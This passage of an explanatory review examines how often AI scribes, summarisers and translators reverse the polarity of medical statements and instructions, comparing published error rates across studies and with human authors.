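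Polarity errors made up 3.9% of Fox and colleagues' findings, while negations made up 29% of Asgari and colleagues' hallucinations. Most of this gap arises because Fox and colleagues' total includes omissions. If Asgari and colleagues' 1,712 omissions are added to their hallucinations, the share of negations falls to 2.9%. The methods are too different for the similarity to mean much, but reversals were a small minority of all errors in both studies.

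Fox and colleagues also cite a company's study of its own scribe, in which doctors working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The doctors who checked the GPT-4 notes may therefore have missed some negation errors too, though they had software that highlighted the closest matching sentences.

Reversals also turn up in studies that weren't designed to find them. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record which medicines a patient takes. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. At least one of these errors was a reversal: the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A reversal rate based on all 2,160 data points would be misleadingly low, because many of them were names,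 dates of birth and tablet strengths, which have no polarity to reverse. It would be more useful to divide the number of reversed allergy entries by the total number of allergy entries.

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) tested smaller models on reports about removing blood clots from the brain. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Three-quarters of the hallucinations gave the wrong side or the wrong blood vessel. These are errors of location, not polarity, even though left and right are opposites. The paper's examples also include one clear reversal, in which a model classed a successful treatment as unsuccessful.

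### Discharge summaries in plain language

Patients are less likely than doctors to notice when a statement about their treatment has been reversed. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 hospital discharge summaries for patients. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level from 11th grade to 6th.

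Two junior doctors each compared the 50 new summaries with the originals. They judged the summary completely correct in 54 of their 100 reviews and raised a possible safety concern in 18. Since both doctors reviewed every summary, those 18 concerns involved between nine and 18 summaries. The doctors agreed on whether a summary was completely correct only 48% of the time.

The researchers sorted the 46 reviews that reported inaccuracies into 24 omissions, four hallucinations and 18 others. They published all four comments about hallucinations.

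- The summary said that the patient's dizziness had improved, which the original didn't mention.
- It contained wrong abbreviations and laboratory numbers.
- It mentioned an infection, although the original gave no indication of one.
- It gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital, which the original didn't mention.

None of these is clearly a reversal. The infection would be one if the original had ruled it out, but not if the original didn't mention it. The 18 other inaccuracies could also include reversals, but the paper gives only one example of them.

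The hospital in the study puts its advice on what patients should do in a separate document, the discharge instructions, which GPT-4 didn't rewrite. The study therefore couldn't have found many reversed instructions, and its results can't show how often a model would turn "stop the water tablets" into "continue the water tablets".

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a 2026 study, includes follow-up instructions. The researchers had small models turn 14 discharge letters into notes for patients. That is enough letters to compare writing styles but far too few to measure rare reversals. Even if a model reversed nothing in all 14, it could still have a true reversal rate as high as 19% of letters.

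The labels in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) are better suited to the question because they separate contradicted facts from unsupported ones. Annotators compare a summary for the patient with the doctors' account of the hospital stay. According to their guidelines, most errors are unsupported facts, which have separate labels for conditions, medicines, times, numbers and so on. Contradictions have only one label, so a tester would still have to pick out the reversals.

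### Translated instructions

Translation is a useful comparison because a translation should keep every instruction, so a missing prohibition is always an error. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, examined instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. Kurtzman, writing for the University of California, reports that translations of 100 sets of instructions were 92% accurate in Spanish and 81% accurate in Chinese.

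Kurtzman also reports that 2% in Spanish and 8% in Chinese could have caused significant harm, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all the translations or only of the inaccurate ones. Either way, reversals that could have caused significant harm made up at most 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones. Carroll, for Reuters Health, adds that one translation could have led to a life-threatening medication error, but the cause could have been a reversed instruction or the wrong drug or dose.

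Most of the potentially harmful translations resulted from grammar or typing errors in the English text that would not have confused an English reader. Such errors can change polarity. Suppose a doctor types "Do not drive if you feel dizzy call us", meaning "Do not drive. If you feel dizzy, call us." A program could translate it as "Do not drive if you feel dizzy. Call us." The translation keeps the "not" but seems to allow patients who feel well to drive.

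A program can also reverse an instruction written in correct English. For example, it might take the medical "hold" in its everyday sense and tell patients to keep the tablets that they should pause.

Newer tools do better in some languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, a later study by Kong, Fernandez, Khoong and colleagues, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese but did worse in Russian. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, finding no harmful errors rules out only fairly high error rates unless the sample is large.

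Translation quality ratings are not designed to count reversals. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had native speakers of seven languages rate translations of 20 common phrases for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity. A reversed instruction and a garbled one could get the same low score for meaning, although the reversed one is more dangerous because the patient can follow it.

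*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) uses a questionnaire to test whether people understand translated advice about medicines. A similar questionnaire could be used to count reversals by asking readers whether to take the medicine and comparing their answers with the original advice. The translated questions also need careful checking. The researchers translated theirs with Google Translate and used ChatGPT to look for grammatical errors, but this check could miss a dropped "not" because the question may still be grammatical.

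### Summaries of medical research

A summary of a trial can reverse its source by reporting that a treatment helped when the trial found that it made no difference or did harm. *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used human ratings of coherence, factual consistency, comprehensiveness and potential harm. None of these ratings measures the direction of the effect on its own. For the summaries of Cochrane reviews described earlier, annotators labelled the direction separately.

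A more common fault is making a finding sound broader than it was. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

Overgeneralising keeps the direction of the finding and changes only who or what it applies to. These examples are invented.

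| Source | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain in 60 women with arthritis. | The drug reduces pain. | Overgeneralised |
| The drug reduced pain in women but increased it in men. | The drug reduces pain. | Partial reversal (men) |
| The trial was too small to show whether the drug reduces pain. | The drug does not reduce pain. | Overstated |
| The drug increased pain. | The drug reduces pain. | Reversal |

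The first two summaries are identical, so a tester can't tell a partial reversal from an overgeneralisation without checking whether the source reports the opposite result for some group. If the summary overgeneralises, a man who takes the drug is relying on evidence that doesn't cover him, but if it partially reverses the source, the evidence shows that the drug would make him worse. The rates of 26% to 73% could include some partial reversals, but the study didn't set out to count them.

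Peters and Chin-Yee also report that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to contain broad generalisations, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. An odds ratio overstates the difference between two rates when the outcome is common. For example, if 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

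### How often people misreport their sources

Human authors make many of the same mistakes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked claims in medical publications against the sources they cited. Of the 32,074 claims, an estimated 16.9% misrepresented their source in some way and 8.0% had a major error, meaning the source didn't support the claim at all.

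Baethge and Jergas's summary figures don't separate contradictions from unsupported claims. Their example of a major error is a statement that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, keep their immediate memory span, when the cited sources never mention the syndrome. Their 8.0% rate of major errors therefore combines two problems that Xu and colleagues counted separately in Google's AI Overviews, where cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims and didn't mention another 7.0%. The combined 9.7% is the fairer comparison with 8.0%, but it doesn't show that Google's model and medical authors are equally reliable, because they make different kinds of claims about different sources.

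The error rate in medical papers hasn't fallen since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, gave a total of 25.4%, but most of the difference from the newer 16.9% comes from a change in method. Some studies report only how many references they checked, and authors often cite a reference more than once. The newer review estimates the missing number of quotations, which makes the denominator larger. Applying the same adjustment to the 28 older studies gives 17.0%.

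Studies disagree on whether clinicians or models hallucinate more in clinical notes. Asgari and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations in clinicians' notes than in GPT-4's, but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another company's study of its own scribe, which found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes. None of these figures shows whether people reverse polarity more or less often than models.

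People can omit a crucial word when summarizing. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers noticed that a human-written summary recommended "inhalation of 100%", omitting the word "oxygen". A reader will notice that omission because the phrase makes no sense, but a sentence that has lost its "not" usually still reads normally.

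### First aid, poisons, chemicals and machines

None of the studies above measures reversals in first-aid advice, poisoning instructions, chemical-handling rules or equipment manuals, though other studies may have. The rates for clinical notes are no substitute, because a note mostly records what happened, while a safety manual tells people what to do and contains many prohibitions, exceptions and steps that must be done in order.

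Chemistry teachers tell students to "add the acid to the water, never the water to the acid," because adding water to concentrated acid can make it boil and spit. A summary that reads "Add the water to the acid, never the acid to the water" contains the same words, including "never", but gives the dangerous instruction.

A tester could begin with a few hundred instructions from real manuals and safety sheets, have several systems summarise them, and use the labelling and sampling methods described earlier.

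### The published rates side by side

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies with hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence. If each of their 191 hallucinated sentences were in a different note, 42% of the notes would contain one. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

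In this table, a dash means that the published totals don't separate reversals from other errors.

| Study | Model or period | Unit | All errors counted | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Note sentence | 1.47% hallucinated | About 0.43% (negation errors) |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, June and August 2026 | Note | 31.3% with at least one error | Up to 4.2% from the strict polarity search |
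| Menz and colleagues | Scribe with video, published 2026 | Data point | 2% | At least 0.05% (one case) |
| Zaretsky and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Review of a summary | 46% not completely correct | – |
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate, 2017 algorithm | Translation | 8% in Spanish, 19% in Chinese | – |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate | Translated sentence | Up to 10% in Spanish and Chinese | – |
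| Peters and Chin-Yee | Three of ten models, published 2025 | Research summary | 26–73% overgeneralised | – |
| Baethge and Jergas | Human authors, 1984–2022 | Quotation | 16.9% | – |
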